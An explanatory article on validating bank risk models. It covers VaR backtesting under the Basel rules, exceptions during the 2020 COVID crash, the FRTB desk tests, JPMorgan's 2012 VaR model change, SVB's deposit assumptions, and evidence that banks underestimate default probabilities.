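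The Basel test encourages such a margin because it penalizes banks for too many exceptions but never for too few. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, listed this one-sided penalty as a further cause of high VaRs. An overstated VaR is safer than an understated one, but it makes the bank hold more capital than the rule intends and gives managers a poor measure of the risk they are taking.

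Banks also have an incentive to understate their risk. Suppose a correct VaR is $100 million, which requires $300 million of capital at the lowest multiplier of 3. A bank that reports $50 million instead will probably land in the red zone, but even with a multiplier of 4 it needs only $200 million. The multiplier alone therefore doesn't deter a bank that is willing to understate its risk by half, and supervisors have to rely on their power to disallow the model. In the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), Begley and co-authors report that large banks that stood to save more capital under-reported trading risk, and did so most when the financial system was under stress.

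O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, followed five large US banks from the early 2000s through the 2008 crisis, which they date from June 2007. Exception rates ranged from zero to 0.4% before the crisis and from 2.7% to 10% during it. Over the two periods combined, the rates at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%. A validator who looked only at the combined rate would have passed those four banks' models, although their VaRs were wrong in both periods and the timing test rejected the models of all five banks.

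The models were slow to react partly because of how they were built. Three of the five banks used historical simulation, and across all five the average history was about three years long, so a few weeks of turmoil changed the estimate very little. The market data were also about a month out of date on average. At the two worst-performing banks, the average VaR during the crisis was less than 30% of the level needed to cover losses on 99% of days. In the same period, GARCH models fitted to the banks' past profits had exception rates of 2.4% to 3.4%, which were also too high but much lower than the worst banks' rates, and the exceptions showed little clustering.

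The banks' detailed knowledge of their positions still had some value. O'Brien and Szerszeń found that the banks' VaRs were generally better than the simpler models at predicting which days would bring large gains or losses, except at the two worst-performing banks during the crisis. A bank's model could therefore be useful for ranking days by risk and still be badly calibrated. The GARCH model was better calibrated, but it tended to overreact to a single large loss. The published version, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), adds the years after the crisis, when the banks' VaRs were again too high. O'Brien and Szerszeń recommend combining the two approaches by applying a fast-moving estimate of volatility to a bank's current positions.

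### March 2020

When COVID-19 reached world markets, many banks had exceptions at the same time. In *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021) counted 57 at nine of the largest US banks in the first quarter of 2020. That was an average of 6.3 per bank, whereas a correct model would average less than one per quarter. Without intervention, the resulting higher multipliers would have raised capital requirements for market risk by about $3.3 billion.

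US regulators first froze the multipliers at their end-2019 level and later removed all exceptions between March 6 and March 27 from the record. They kept the exceptions outside those dates, which they traced mostly to month-end valuation adjustments or to risks particular to one bank. They argued that the market had caused the March exceptions and that raising capital requirements then would make banks cut back on lending and trading.

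To test the first part of that argument, Abboud and colleagues ran standard VaR models on a simple portfolio of stocks, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. The best GARCH model had 6 exceptions in the quarter, and historical simulation had 9. So the banks did about as well as the best benchmark, on much more complicated portfolios. This is good evidence that replacing their models with standard ones would not have prevented the exceptions. The benchmarks were wrong too, so the comparison does not show that the banks' VaRs were right. The banks' habit of overstating VaR may also have kept their counts down. A GARCH model with week-old data and parameters from 2019 had 11 exceptions instead of 6, which points to a problem a validator could fix.

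Other regulators gave relief in different ways. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let banks offset the increase by reducing the capital they held for risks their VaR models left out. The PRA, the Bank's supervisory arm, gives an example in *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020). A bank with nine exceptions has its VaR-based requirement raised from 1,000 to 1,283, but its requirement for the omitted risks falls from 400 to 117, so the total does not change.

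The European Central Bank instead lowered a separate part of the multiplier that supervisors set by judgment, according to Mondaq's *ECB banking supervision provides temporary relief for capital requirements for market risk*. Risk.net's *Rewards for failure* pointed out that this helped banks with better models least, presumably because that part was already low or zero for them.

The 1996 text had allowed for such a case, since a sudden change in market behavior can produce many exceptions with the same cause. But someone then has to decide whether the model failed or the market changed, and the number of exceptions isn't enough to tell. Regulators also needed the benchmark models and data showing which markets had moved.

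### Losses too rare to test

A year of results can show roughly how often losses exceed VaR in that year's conditions, but it provides very little evidence about the size of the worst losses. If a disastrous loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each day, there is a 78% chance that a 250-day record will contain no such loss. The Basel count also ignores the size of exceptions, so it treats a model with three losses just beyond VaR the same as a model with three losses five times as large.

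One response is to forecast the average loss on days when losses exceed VaR, a measure called *expected shortfall*. This addresses the right question, how large those losses are, but with a correct 99% model there are only two or three such days a year to check the forecast against. O'Brien and Szerszen found that during the crisis, their expected shortfall estimates for days with exceptions were 17% to 45% below the actual average loss at all five banks they studied. They suggested that banks also use stress exercises, which estimate losses in a chosen scenario instead of inferring them from recent frequencies.

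### The current rule

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's newer standard, part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), bases capital on expected shortfall under stressed conditions. Under the committee's *Internal models approach*, supervisors still backtest with VaR. The zones are the same, and the multiplier now runs from 1.50 to 2.00. Banks must leave fees out of the results. They count exceptions separately for actual and hypothetical results and use the higher number. A day with missing data generally counts as an exception.

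The standard also tests each trading desk. A desk loses the right to use the bank's model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. The first limit is lenient, since a desk with five times the permitted exception rate would stay within it about 52% of the time, by the binomial calculation.

In a second desk-level check, the bank takes the profit or loss that the risk model calculates from market movements on each of 250 days and compares it with the figure from the desk's own pricing systems. If the two series have a rank correlation below 0.70, or their distributions differ too much, the desk must use the regulators' standard formula. This test makes better use of the data than the first because even quiet days supply evidence, so it can reveal a missing risk before that risk causes a large loss. It checks whether the model values the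 positions properly, but not whether it forecasts market movements well.

Adoption is uneven. Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework* lists Australia, Canada, China and Japan among the jurisdictions that have moved ahead with the wider Basel package, and calls the US timetable very uncertain. The EU has postponed the market-risk rules several times, most recently to January 1, 2027, and the European Commission has adopted measures to offset their effect on capital for three years, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026). Under *3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking* (2026), an EU bank qualifies for the overall offset only if its requirement on March 31, 2027 is higher under the new rules than under the old ones. The UK has delayed the rules until January 1, 2028, according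 to Central Banking's *BoE delays implementing new market risk framework until 2028*.

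## JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank: models changed after they reported too much risk

A bank that exceeds a risk limit can reduce the risk or change how it measures it, and changing the measurement is usually cheaper. JPMorgan replaced a VaR model in January 2012 while one of its offices was over its limit. Silicon Valley Bank changed an assumption in its interest-rate model in 2022, after the model had shown that the bank was exceeding its own limits. JPMorgan's argument for replacing its model was partly right, so a validator could not simply have dismissed it.

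### A target for lower measured risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies defaulting. One side pays regular premiums, and the other pays out if a company defaults. In 2012 the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion, in what newspapers called the London Whale affair.

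JPMorgan's management task force published its account in January 2013. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a longer one, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), in March. The subcommittee's staff collected nearly 90,000 documents and reviewed more than 200 recorded calls and messages for it.

In late 2011, senior managers told the investment office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the risk-scaled total that determines how much capital a bank must hold. The obvious way was to sell positions. The traders estimated that this would cost $400 million to $516 million, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2012), a letter to regulators from the subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin. (Levin wrote it in 2013, and the printed date is a slip.)

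On December 22, 2011, Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the traders, sent the head of the office, Ina Drew, a plan to cut risk-weighted assets by $13 billion. Changes to three risk models would account for $7 billion of the cut, and trading out of positions for only $2 billion. The change to the VaR model would contribute only $0.5 billion, but the bank also used a VaR limit to control the office's day-to-day risk.

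### Who proposed the new VaR model, and why

Martin-Artajo gave the work to Patrick Hagan, a quantitative analyst who worked with the traders and had never designed a VaR model. Hagan told the subcommittee that he began work on two related models in the summer of 2011, with the stated aim of lowering the office's risk-weighted assets. He adapted one of them into the new VaR model in October and November, and felt "rushed". The bank told the subcommittee that letting an employee design the risk model for their own business unit was somewhat unusual but did not break its rules.

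Hagan, Drew and Martin-Artajo all believed that the old model overstated risk. The bank calculated this VaR at the 95% level, so losses should have exceeded it on 12 or 13 days a year. Hagan said that this had not happened once in the previous year. If the model were correct and days were independent, the chance of a year with no such days would be about three in a million.

This is strong evidence that the bank's total VaR was too high, as it was at many US and Canadian banks. It is much weaker evidence about one portfolio within it, because adding up different businesses' figures can inflate the total even if one desk's figure is about right or too low. The traders were also changing this portfolio quickly, so last year's record covered different positions.

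Hagan's account of the new model should also have prompted questions. He had written that his method would generally lead to higher VaR, but it produced lower figures. He told the subcommittee that he had never fully understood the old model and did not know exactly why the results differed.

### Four days over the limit

In December and early January, the traders bought large amounts of default protection, which raised the old model's VaR. On January 16, 2012, the office exceeded its $95 million limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. The bank stayed over its limit for four trading days.

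The office's chief risk officer, Irvin Goldman, wrote to the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, that the traders were offsetting some positions but that the new model was the most important remedy. Goldman expected it to cut the portfolio's VaR by 44%. On January 23, Hogan and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a request to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The request included the same 44% prediction. Martin-Artajo forwarded Goldman's message to Hagan and told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

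### What the reviewers checked and what they missed

JPMorgan's Model Review Group, part of its risk division, had to approve the model. Hagan entered trading data by hand into several spreadsheets each day, which often took hours, and the reviewers called the process "error prone". They asked for a plan to automate it but accepted one with no completion dates. The office never automated the process, and according to the task force, neither the reviewers nor the office's risk staff followed up. Hagan said the office never gave him enough money to build the database he needed.

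The review had larger gaps. The task force found that the group did only limited backtesting, because the investment office lacked the data for more, and never compared the new model's results with the old one's. JPMorgan normally ran a new model beside the existing one for several months and examined any differences. This time, staff of the bank and the office agreed by email that if the January tests looked all right, they would start using the model before the review was finished. The group approved the model on January 30.

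The missing backtest could have provided strong evidence about whether the old VaR was too high. If trading results follow a normal distribution, halving a correct 95% VaR raises the exception rate from 5% to about 20%, or from 3 exceptions to about 12 over 60 trading days. If the old VaR had been double the correct figure, the halved one would have produced about 3.

A backtest that began only in January would have had another problem, because the traders influenced both the model and the results used to test it. The bank later found that they had been overvaluing their positions and added $660 million to the portfolio's first-quarter losses. A validator who relied on the traders' daily figures might have counted too few exceptions.

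The most consequential error was in how the spreadsheet measured past market volatility. It used relative changes in hazard rates, which express how likely companies are to default. According to the task force, the spreadsheet subtracted the old rate from the new one and then divided by the sum of the two, when Hagan had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, dividing the change by the average, 2.5%, gives 40%, while dividing by the sum, 5%, gives 20%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the error halved every change. The task force concluded that the error probably halved measured volatility and lowered the VaR.

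Someone could have found this error without forecasting credit markets, by recalculating a few changes by hand or asking why the two models gave such different results for the same positions. For January 27, the first day the new model applied, the old model gave a VaR of $132 million and the new one $66 million. The subcommittee found no evidence that the reviewers raised concerns about the drop. When its staff showed Hagan the figures a year later, he was very surprised.

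Once the new model was in place, the $95 million limit no longer restrained the traders. Someone at the bank had recommended lowering it to $70 million, but Drew explained to the subcommittee that "everything can't happen at once". The portfolio's net notional value, roughly the amount of default insurance it represented, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. On April 6, the new model put the office's VaR at $68 million and the old one at $192 million, about twice the limit. The subcommittee's comparison shows that the office would have been over its limit continuously from mid-January under the old model.

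### The $6.3 billion projection

A second model, which the investment office did not control, also showed rising risk. The bank's quantitative research group used it to calculate the comprehensive risk measure, an estimate, at 99% confidence, of how much a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. The office's figure was $2.0 billion on January 4 and $3.2 billion on January 18. Technical problems then stopped the calculation for five weeks. The next result, for positions held on February 22, was $6.3 billion.

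Peter Weiland, the office's senior market risk officer, told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked like "garbage", which he later explained meant unreliable. C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who ran the bank's model risk group, investigated and reported on March 7 that the model had not changed. The portfolio had grown by $33 billion, which accounted for the latest $3 billion increase. Weiland and the office's support staff had confirmed the growth. Martin-Artajo disputed the size of the increase and the method. By the time Venkatakrishnan persuaded Drew that the model was right, the traders had made the very large trades of late March.

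Meanwhile, Hagan proposed another way to lower the figures. The bank applied the comprehensive risk measure to some of the office's positions and a different capital model to the rest, and Hagan suggested dividing the positions between the two to minimize the total capital requirement. Colleagues warned him not to put such ideas in emails, then helped him work on the proposal. The bank eventually let him design the initial split, provided that positions stayed in the groups he had put them in.

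Weiland testified in 2013 that the $6.3 billion projection had proved accurate. The actual loss was about $6.2 billion, but the match was partly luck. The model estimated a loss that the February portfolio should exceed in only one year in a hundred, and a single loss cannot show whether such an estimate was right. The actual loss also came from a larger portfolio in fairly calm credit markets, so the projection may well have been too low for the positions the traders held by the end of March.

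The warning deserved attention because the figure had tripled in seven weeks as a result of growth in the portfolio, which Weiland could have checked in the records at the time. Other measures were also rising. On January 6, the office passed a $5 million limit on its sensitivity to small changes in default-insurance prices, and by mid-April it was more than 1,000% over the limit. When Goldman told Drew about such a breach in February, she replied that she had "no memory of this limit" and that it was outdated. From January through April, the office exceeded its five risk limits and loss thresholds more than 330 times.

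Drew, Weiland and the traders argued that one measure after another was badly designed. Any one of these objections might have been right, but they are hard to accept together. The measures used different methods, so a design flaw in one would not explain why the others had also risen. The growth of the portfolio would explain all the increases.

### Where the two accounts differ

The task force and the subcommittee agree on most of the facts but explain the new VaR model differently. The task force emphasized that Martin-Artajo, Hagan and the office's risk staff believed the old model was too conservative, and that the new one was meant to meet upcoming international capital rules. The bank told the subcommittee that it had not changed the model to give the traders more room. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, blamed "sloppy implementation" in remarks published in IBTimes UK's *JP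 Morgan Earnings*.

The subcommittee concluded from emails and calls that a key motive for the new model was to get lower numbers, and that approval was rushed because the traders wanted to end the breach. An examiner from the OCC, the bank's main regulator, told the subcommittee's staff that the timing was "no coincidence". Dimon had acknowledged in testimony in June 2012 that the new model allowed the traders to take more risk. The accounts disagree about how long the work took. The bank described more than a year of planning, the task force dated the work from August to November 2011, and Hagan remembered two months.

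The task force's account calls for some care because Cavanagh was a senior executive reporting on his own bank. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force's views on Dimon's responsibility matched the conclusions Dimon had already reached. But the task force did criticize the Model Review Group, finding some evidence that the group had sped up its work under pressure and may have become more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

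The dispute over motive matters less to a validator than to a prosecutor, because people who sincerely believe a model is too strict will press to replace it just as hard as people who know it is accurate. The subcommittee noted that wanting a lower figure did not necessarily conflict with wanting a more accurate one, since the traders thought the existing models exaggerated their risk.

### What was missing at JPMorgan

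The group approved the model nine months after the 2011 guidance tied effective challenge to competence, independence and influence. The reviewers had some competence, since they recognized that spreadsheets filled in by hand were dangerous, but they missed the faulty formula and did not make the most informative comparison. The OCC later found that many of the bank's VaR developers lacked adequate technical skills, which made careful review more important.

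The group was also formally independent. It did not report to the investment office, and JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described it as independent. People inside the office had less independence. Hagan ran the model he had designed while reporting to the business. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the task force found that some risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge the office.

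Above all, the reviewers lacked influence. Levin reported in the letter to regulators that when the OCC examined the bank's VaR models after the losses, it found the bank using 40 that the Model Review Group had disapproved. In another case, the bank used a model for several years without approval because developers never supplied the documents the group had asked for. The group did not take the matter to senior management. The OCC concluded that the group lacked stature and could not provide effective challenge. A more skilled reviewer might have caught the division error, but the bank routinely used disapproved models, so catching it would not necessarily have kept the new model out of use.

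The OCC had exerted no influence either. The bank had sent it routine notices of the limit breaches and copies of emails about the model change, but the OCC asked no questions at the time.

### What JPMorgan changed

In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model, and the office's reported VaR nearly doubled. In September it introduced a third model, which lowered VaR for the bank as a whole by about 20%. Levin said the portfolio could hardly have become 50% less risky overnight, then much riskier, then 20% less risky again. The subcommittee saw the September change as part of a pattern, but it did not examine the bank's internal documents on that change. A lower figure alone does not show that the third model was wrong.

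The bank also replaced the managers responsible and recovered some of their pay. It set 260 limits for the investment office, including limits on concentrated positions, and required staff to report large or lasting breaches to the chief executive. It planned a central database of models, better tests of how staff implemented models, and more comparison with benchmark models. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) records that the board's risk committee would have to approve hiring or firing the chief risk officer and would get more systematic reports on model approval. The board also halved Dimon's pay, to $11.5 million.

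The subcommittee doubted that more limits and reports would help. Managers had explained away breaches when the portfolio had only five measures, and notices of the VaR breaches had already reached Dimon. The subcommittee recommended that anyone who receives such a notice be required to investigate the cause and make sure traders reduce the position, without raising the limit. The board's power over the chief risk officer's job is probably more useful than the extra limits, because executives would find it harder to remove someone who objects.

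### Silicon Valley Bank's longer-lasting deposits

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology companies and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Banks commonly measure this risk with a model that estimates how a change in rates would affect the value of their assets minus what they owe. The result depends heavily on how long the bank assumes depositors will leave their money, because deposits that pay little interest are worth more to a bank when market rates are higher.

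Suppose a bank has assets worth $100 billion, deposits of $90 billion and therefore $10 billion of equity. Its assets pay fixed rates for an average of four more years, and interest rates rise by two percentage points. The assets lose about 4 × 2% = 8% of their value, or $8 billion. If the bank assumes that deposits will stay for two years at the old low rate, it saves about 2 × 2% × $90 billion = $3.6 billion, so its equity falls by $4.4 billion, or 44%. If it assumes that they will stay for four years, the saving is $7.2 billion and equity falls by only 8%. Changing this assumption may therefore bring the bank back within its risk limit, even though its assets and deposits are the same.

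SVB made this kind of change in April 2022, after its model had shown breaches of the bank's limits on interest-rate risk. The bank changed the model to assume that deposits would stay longer, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, judged this evidence poor in its April 2023 review.

The bank's growth alone is a reason to agree. Its assets rose from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, so most of its deposits had arrived recently, when interest rates were very low. Even a careful study of those deposits could have shown little about how customers would behave when other investments paid more.

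SVB also failed its own stress tests of whether it had enough cash to meet withdrawals. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review, the bank responded to these failures, and to the results of its interest-rate model, by changing its assumptions to reduce the measured risk "rather than fully addressing the underlying risks". It also removed hedges that protected it against rising rates, because its managers focused on short-run profits and on the danger that rates would fall.

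On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold securities and intended to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave on March 10. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

Greg Becker, Silicon Valley Bank's former chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee in May 2023 that no bank could have survived such a fast and large run. That may be true, and a panic is not a fair test of how long deposits last in ordinary times. But it doesn't justify the bank's assumption in 2022 that deposits would last longer, when withdrawals were already persistent and growing.

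A much simpler calculation, valuing SVB's assets at market prices, would have exposed the problem. Kupiec (2023), who devised the 1995 test of exception counts, testified that the bank's regulatory filings were enough to show that it was probably insolvent on that basis by early March. This calculation does not depend on an assumption about how long depositors will stay, so SVB's managers could not have improved the result by changing that assumption.

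### What supervisors said before SVB failed

Federal Reserve examiners noticed weaknesses in SVB's management of interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but issued no formal finding in any of them. They issued one in November 2022 and planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but the bank failed before the downgrade was final. By then it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to CCUL, a credit union association that summarized the review.

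The Federal Reserve blamed its own supervision for part of the delay. Its staff kept collecting evidence and looking for consensus, and the good ratings SVB had received as a smaller bank made it harder to downgrade. A policy shift had also put more of the burden of proof on supervisors and made them reluctant to escalate problems.

Of the three conditions for effective challenge, SVB most clearly lacked independence inside the bank, because the managers responsible for the breaches could make them disappear by changing an assumption. Influence was also missing inside the bank, since the board did not get adequate information about the risks and did not hold managers to account. The supervisors were independent and competent enough to see the weakness, even if they underestimated it. But they did not use their influence in time, and the bank failed before it could reform its own practice.

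### Who should have to justify the change

Banks should allow traders and managers to propose changes to the models that measure their risk. They often know the positions best, and Hagan was probably right that the bank's total VaR was too high. If only outsiders could propose changes, a bank might keep using a faulty model for years.

People look for errors selectively. Suppose an office has ten reasonable ways to estimate its risk. Each is right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20%. If the office proposes whichever gives the lowest figure, that figure will be about 31% too low on average, even if every calculation is honest. A reviewer who sees only the chosen model may find nothing wrong with it, so the reviewer also needs to know which alternatives the office tried and whether it ever proposes changes that raise its measured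 risk. If the changes have all gone in one direction, the reviewer has good reason to demand stronger evidence, as with one-sided overrides of a credit model.

The selection is worse when an office is over its limit, because that is when it has the most reason to look for faults in its model. A bank can reduce this pressure by keeping the old model and its limit in force until the reviewers have compared the two models on the same positions and explained the difference. If they accept the new model, the bank should reset the limit at the same time. JPMorgan had set its $95 million limit using the old model's figures, and the same limit allowed about twice as much risk under the new model.

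In the 2013 letter, Levin proposed that regulators go further and bar unconventional modeling techniques until a bank shows that they are at least as accurate and reliable as the ones they replace. This rule would delay some real improvements, and it would work only if the regulator had staff who could judge the evidence. Under it, JPMorgan would have had to explain the 50% drop before its traders could take the extra risk that the drop allowed.

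US supervisors have since become more flexible. The 2026 guidance allows early use of a model for urgent business needs, and JPMorgan's investment office could have described its breach of the VaR limit in January 2012 as such a need.

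## Default estimates that set banks' own capital requirements

JPMorgan's investment office and Silicon Valley Bank changed their models after breaching a limit. Banks that calculate their capital requirements from their own default estimates always have a reason to prefer low estimates, because a lower probability of default immediately reduces the capital they must hold. When the borrowers are safe companies that rarely default, outcomes analysis may need many years of results to show that the estimate was too low. A small cut in the estimate also reduces required capital the most for these borrowers, which gives banks the strongest incentive to underestimate their risk.

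### How a lower estimate saves capital

Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in 2007, gave banks two ways to calculate the risk-weighted assets for a loan. Under the standardized approach, regulators set the risk weights. An unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating had a weight of 100%, so a €100 million loan added €100 million to risk-weighted assets and, with a capital requirement of 8%, required €8 million of capital. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the weight depends on the bank's own estimate of the borrower's probability of default (PD), and supervisors must approve the model behind it. In an advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

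A formula converts the PD into capital. It first works out the default rate among similar borrowers in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse:

bad-year default rate = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) + 3.09 × √*R*) / √(1 − *R*)].

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and *R* measures how strongly the borrowers' fortunes depend on the same economy. For large companies, *R* ranges from 12% to 24% and is highest for the safest companies. A PD of 0.06% gives a bad-year default rate of 2.3%, and a PD of 0.53% gives 10.1%. The formula multiplies this rate by the share of a loan the bank loses in a default, typically 45% in the simpler version. It then subtracts the losses expected in an average year and adjusts for the length of the loan. For the €100 million loan, the bank needs about €1.9 million of capital at a PD of 0.06% and €6.1 million at 0.53%.

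Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so a bank that needs less capital can fund the same loan more cheaply. It can also lend more with the capital it has.

### What a year without defaults can show

Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 safe companies and none defaults within a year. If defaults are independent and each company has a true PD of *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1,000, which is 5% when *p* is 0.30%. The bank can rule out a PD above 0.30% with 95% confidence, but its results are consistent with any lower PD. For *n* borrowers with no defaults, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. To support a PD of 0.06% in this way, the bank would need about 5,000 borrowers and no defaults.

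A few defaults do not help much more. With a PD of 0.06%, the bank expects 0.6 defaults among the 1,000 companies. A validator who objects at three or more defaults will reject a correct estimate about 2% of the time. They will catch an estimate that is half the true PD only 12% of the time, and one that is a fifth of it 58% of the time. Daily trading results allow a much stronger test.

In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche turned the upper bound into a method for setting PDs. Suppose the bank has sorted its 1,000 companies into three grades, with 500 in the safest, 300 in the middle and 200 in the riskiest. If the ranking is right, companies in the safest grade are no more likely to default than the others, so all 1,000 count as evidence about that grade and its bound is 0.30%. For the middle grade, only the 500 companies in the middle and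 riskiest grades count, which gives 0.60%. The riskiest grade has only its own 200 companies, which gives 1.49%.

The method assumes that the bank has ranked its borrowers correctly, and its results depend on the confidence level. Lowering that level from 95% to 50% reduces the bound for the safest grade from 0.30% to 0.07%. Pluto and Tasche preferred moderate levels and acknowledged that their PDs might look rather high. But nobody can tell from a portfolio without defaults which level is right, so a validator and a developer who agree on every fact could still reach estimates that differ by a factor of four.

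These bounds also assume that companies default independently. But defaults cluster in recessions, so a year without any may only mean that the economy did well. Pluto and Tasche allowed for this with a shared economic factor like the one in the Basel formula. *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) sets out the derivation. Once the state of the economy is fixed, the companies default independently, so one can calculate the chance of no defaults in each state and average over the states.

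With *R* at 12%, the bound for 1,000 companies rises from 0.30% to about 1.1%. If the true PD were 1.1%, the default rate in a one-in-ten good year would be about 0.18%. At that rate, the bank would have a 17% chance of seeing no defaults. More years of data help, but five good years in a row contain little information about a recession.

A bank may still have sound reasons for a PD of 0.06%. For instance, it may base the estimate on rating agencies' records, which cover decades of defaults and many more companies than one bank lends to. The validator then has to judge whether those companies resemble the bank's borrowers, and the bank's own results are not enough to decide that.

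### The same German companies at different banks

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, overcame the shortage of defaults by pooling the records of 45 German banks. They used loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012, taken from the German central bank's register of large loans. The banks were moving their loans to the IRB approach one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. During the transition they reported PDs for all these loans, but only the PDs in approved portfolios affected their capital requirements.

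A company might therefore borrow from one bank where its PD affected the capital requirement and another where it did not. Both banks were estimating the same probability, but for the same company in the same year, the PDs that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower.

The PDs in approved portfolios were also too low compared with actual defaults. Their average PD was 1.8%, but 2.6% of borrowers defaulted. In the other portfolios, the average PD was 2.6% and 2.2% defaulted. The PDs in approved portfolios were too low in all five years, which covered both a downturn and a recovery, so the recession alone does not explain the error. Although the models for approved portfolios were less well calibrated, they were better at telling future defaulters from other borrowers.

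Behn and colleagues divided the loans in approved portfolios into four equal groups by reported PD:

| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported PD | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, from reported PDs | Capital per €100, from actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | About 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
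| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

By one rough calculation, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital if the formula had used actual default rates. That would have been a 76% increase in the existing requirement for the unsecured part of these loans. The group with the lowest estimated probabilities of default accounted for €24.4 billion of the increase.

Sorting loans by reported PD probably exaggerates the error in the lowest-PD group, because that group collects companies whose risk the banks underestimated by accident. But accidental errors would have the opposite effect in the highest-PD group, which collects companies whose risk was overestimated, and defaults exceeded the estimates there too.

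Banks with less capital underreported PDs the most, giving the same company a lower PD in the same year than better-capitalized banks did. This pattern reversed at banks with capital ratios above 16.7%. Banks that depended more on income from lending also reported lower PDs, while the larger of these 45 banks reported somewhat higher ones.

### Whether the banks knew

Interest rates averaged 8.8% in the approved portfolios and 7.9% in the others, and they were higher in the approved portfolios even for loans to the same company in the same year. Behn and colleagues took this as a sign that the banks knew the loans were riskier than the PDs implied. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the rest, because the register does not record interest rates and the researchers had to work them out for a small subset of the loans.

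They did not accuse the banks of fraud, and they considered more innocent explanations. Suppose three banks' models give a company PDs of 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6%. If the bank with the lowest estimate offers the best terms and wins the loan, only the 0.2% enters the register, even though the three models may be right on average. This probably happened in some cases, but a bank that won loans this way should have been charging less, and these banks charged more.

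The underreporting came mainly from new lending. When a portfolio moved to the IRB approach, the PDs of existing borrowers did not change significantly, so a validator checking for a drop after approval would have found nothing unusual. But by 2010, the PDs of loans made in the first year of the new rules understated actual defaults by about one percentage point more than those of loans made the year before. One possible reason is that banks had less incentive to record unfavorable impressions, such as doubts about a company's managers. As with the loan officers who re-entered applicants' details, the inputs can go wrong while the approved model stays the same.

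The rules required banks to validate each model every year and correct it if the PDs did not match defaults, but a single bank often had too little data to tell. On average, each of the 45 banks had about 1,060 of these loans in a year, so a group containing a quarter of them would have 265. If those 265 loans had a true PD of 0.06%, as the banks reported for the safest group, the chance of two or more defaults would be only 1%. At the actual default rate of 0.53%, the chance would be 41%. A validator who objected only after two or more defaults would therefore have missed this ninefold error 59% of the time.

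Over five years, a similar test would catch the error about 92% of the time if defaults were independent. But many banks spread their loans across more than 100 models, which leaves far fewer loans for testing each one. Supervisors had the same problem because they also examined models one at a time, and they did not see the interest rates either.

### Comparing banks with one another

Benchmarking across banks does not require waiting for defaults. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared estimates from banks that lent to the same company through a syndicated loan, so differences between their PDs could not come from differences between their customers. As in Germany, banks with less capital reported lower risk. This held after controlling for the tendency of some banks to rate all borrowers more generously. Low-capital banks' estimates were also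 less closely related to loan prices, which suggests that the estimates contained less information.

An earlier version of the study, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models* (2014), estimated the portfolio-level difference in PD at up to one percentage point. Plosser and Santos found the strongest effect for large, risky and opaque borrowers, while in Germany it was strongest for the companies with the lowest PDs. Both patterns fit the incentive to report low PDs, because a small reduction saves the most capital when the PD is already low, and outsiders find a low PD hardest to dispute when they know little about the company.

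In 2013 the Basel Committee ran a larger comparison, asking 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions to assess the same governments, banks and companies. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) summarizes the results using a starting capital ratio of 10%. Differences in the estimates would have changed that ratio by less than one percentage point at 22 of the 32 banks, and by as much as two points in either direction at the outliers. Supervisors can use such an exercise to find unusually low estimates without knowing any borrower's true PD.

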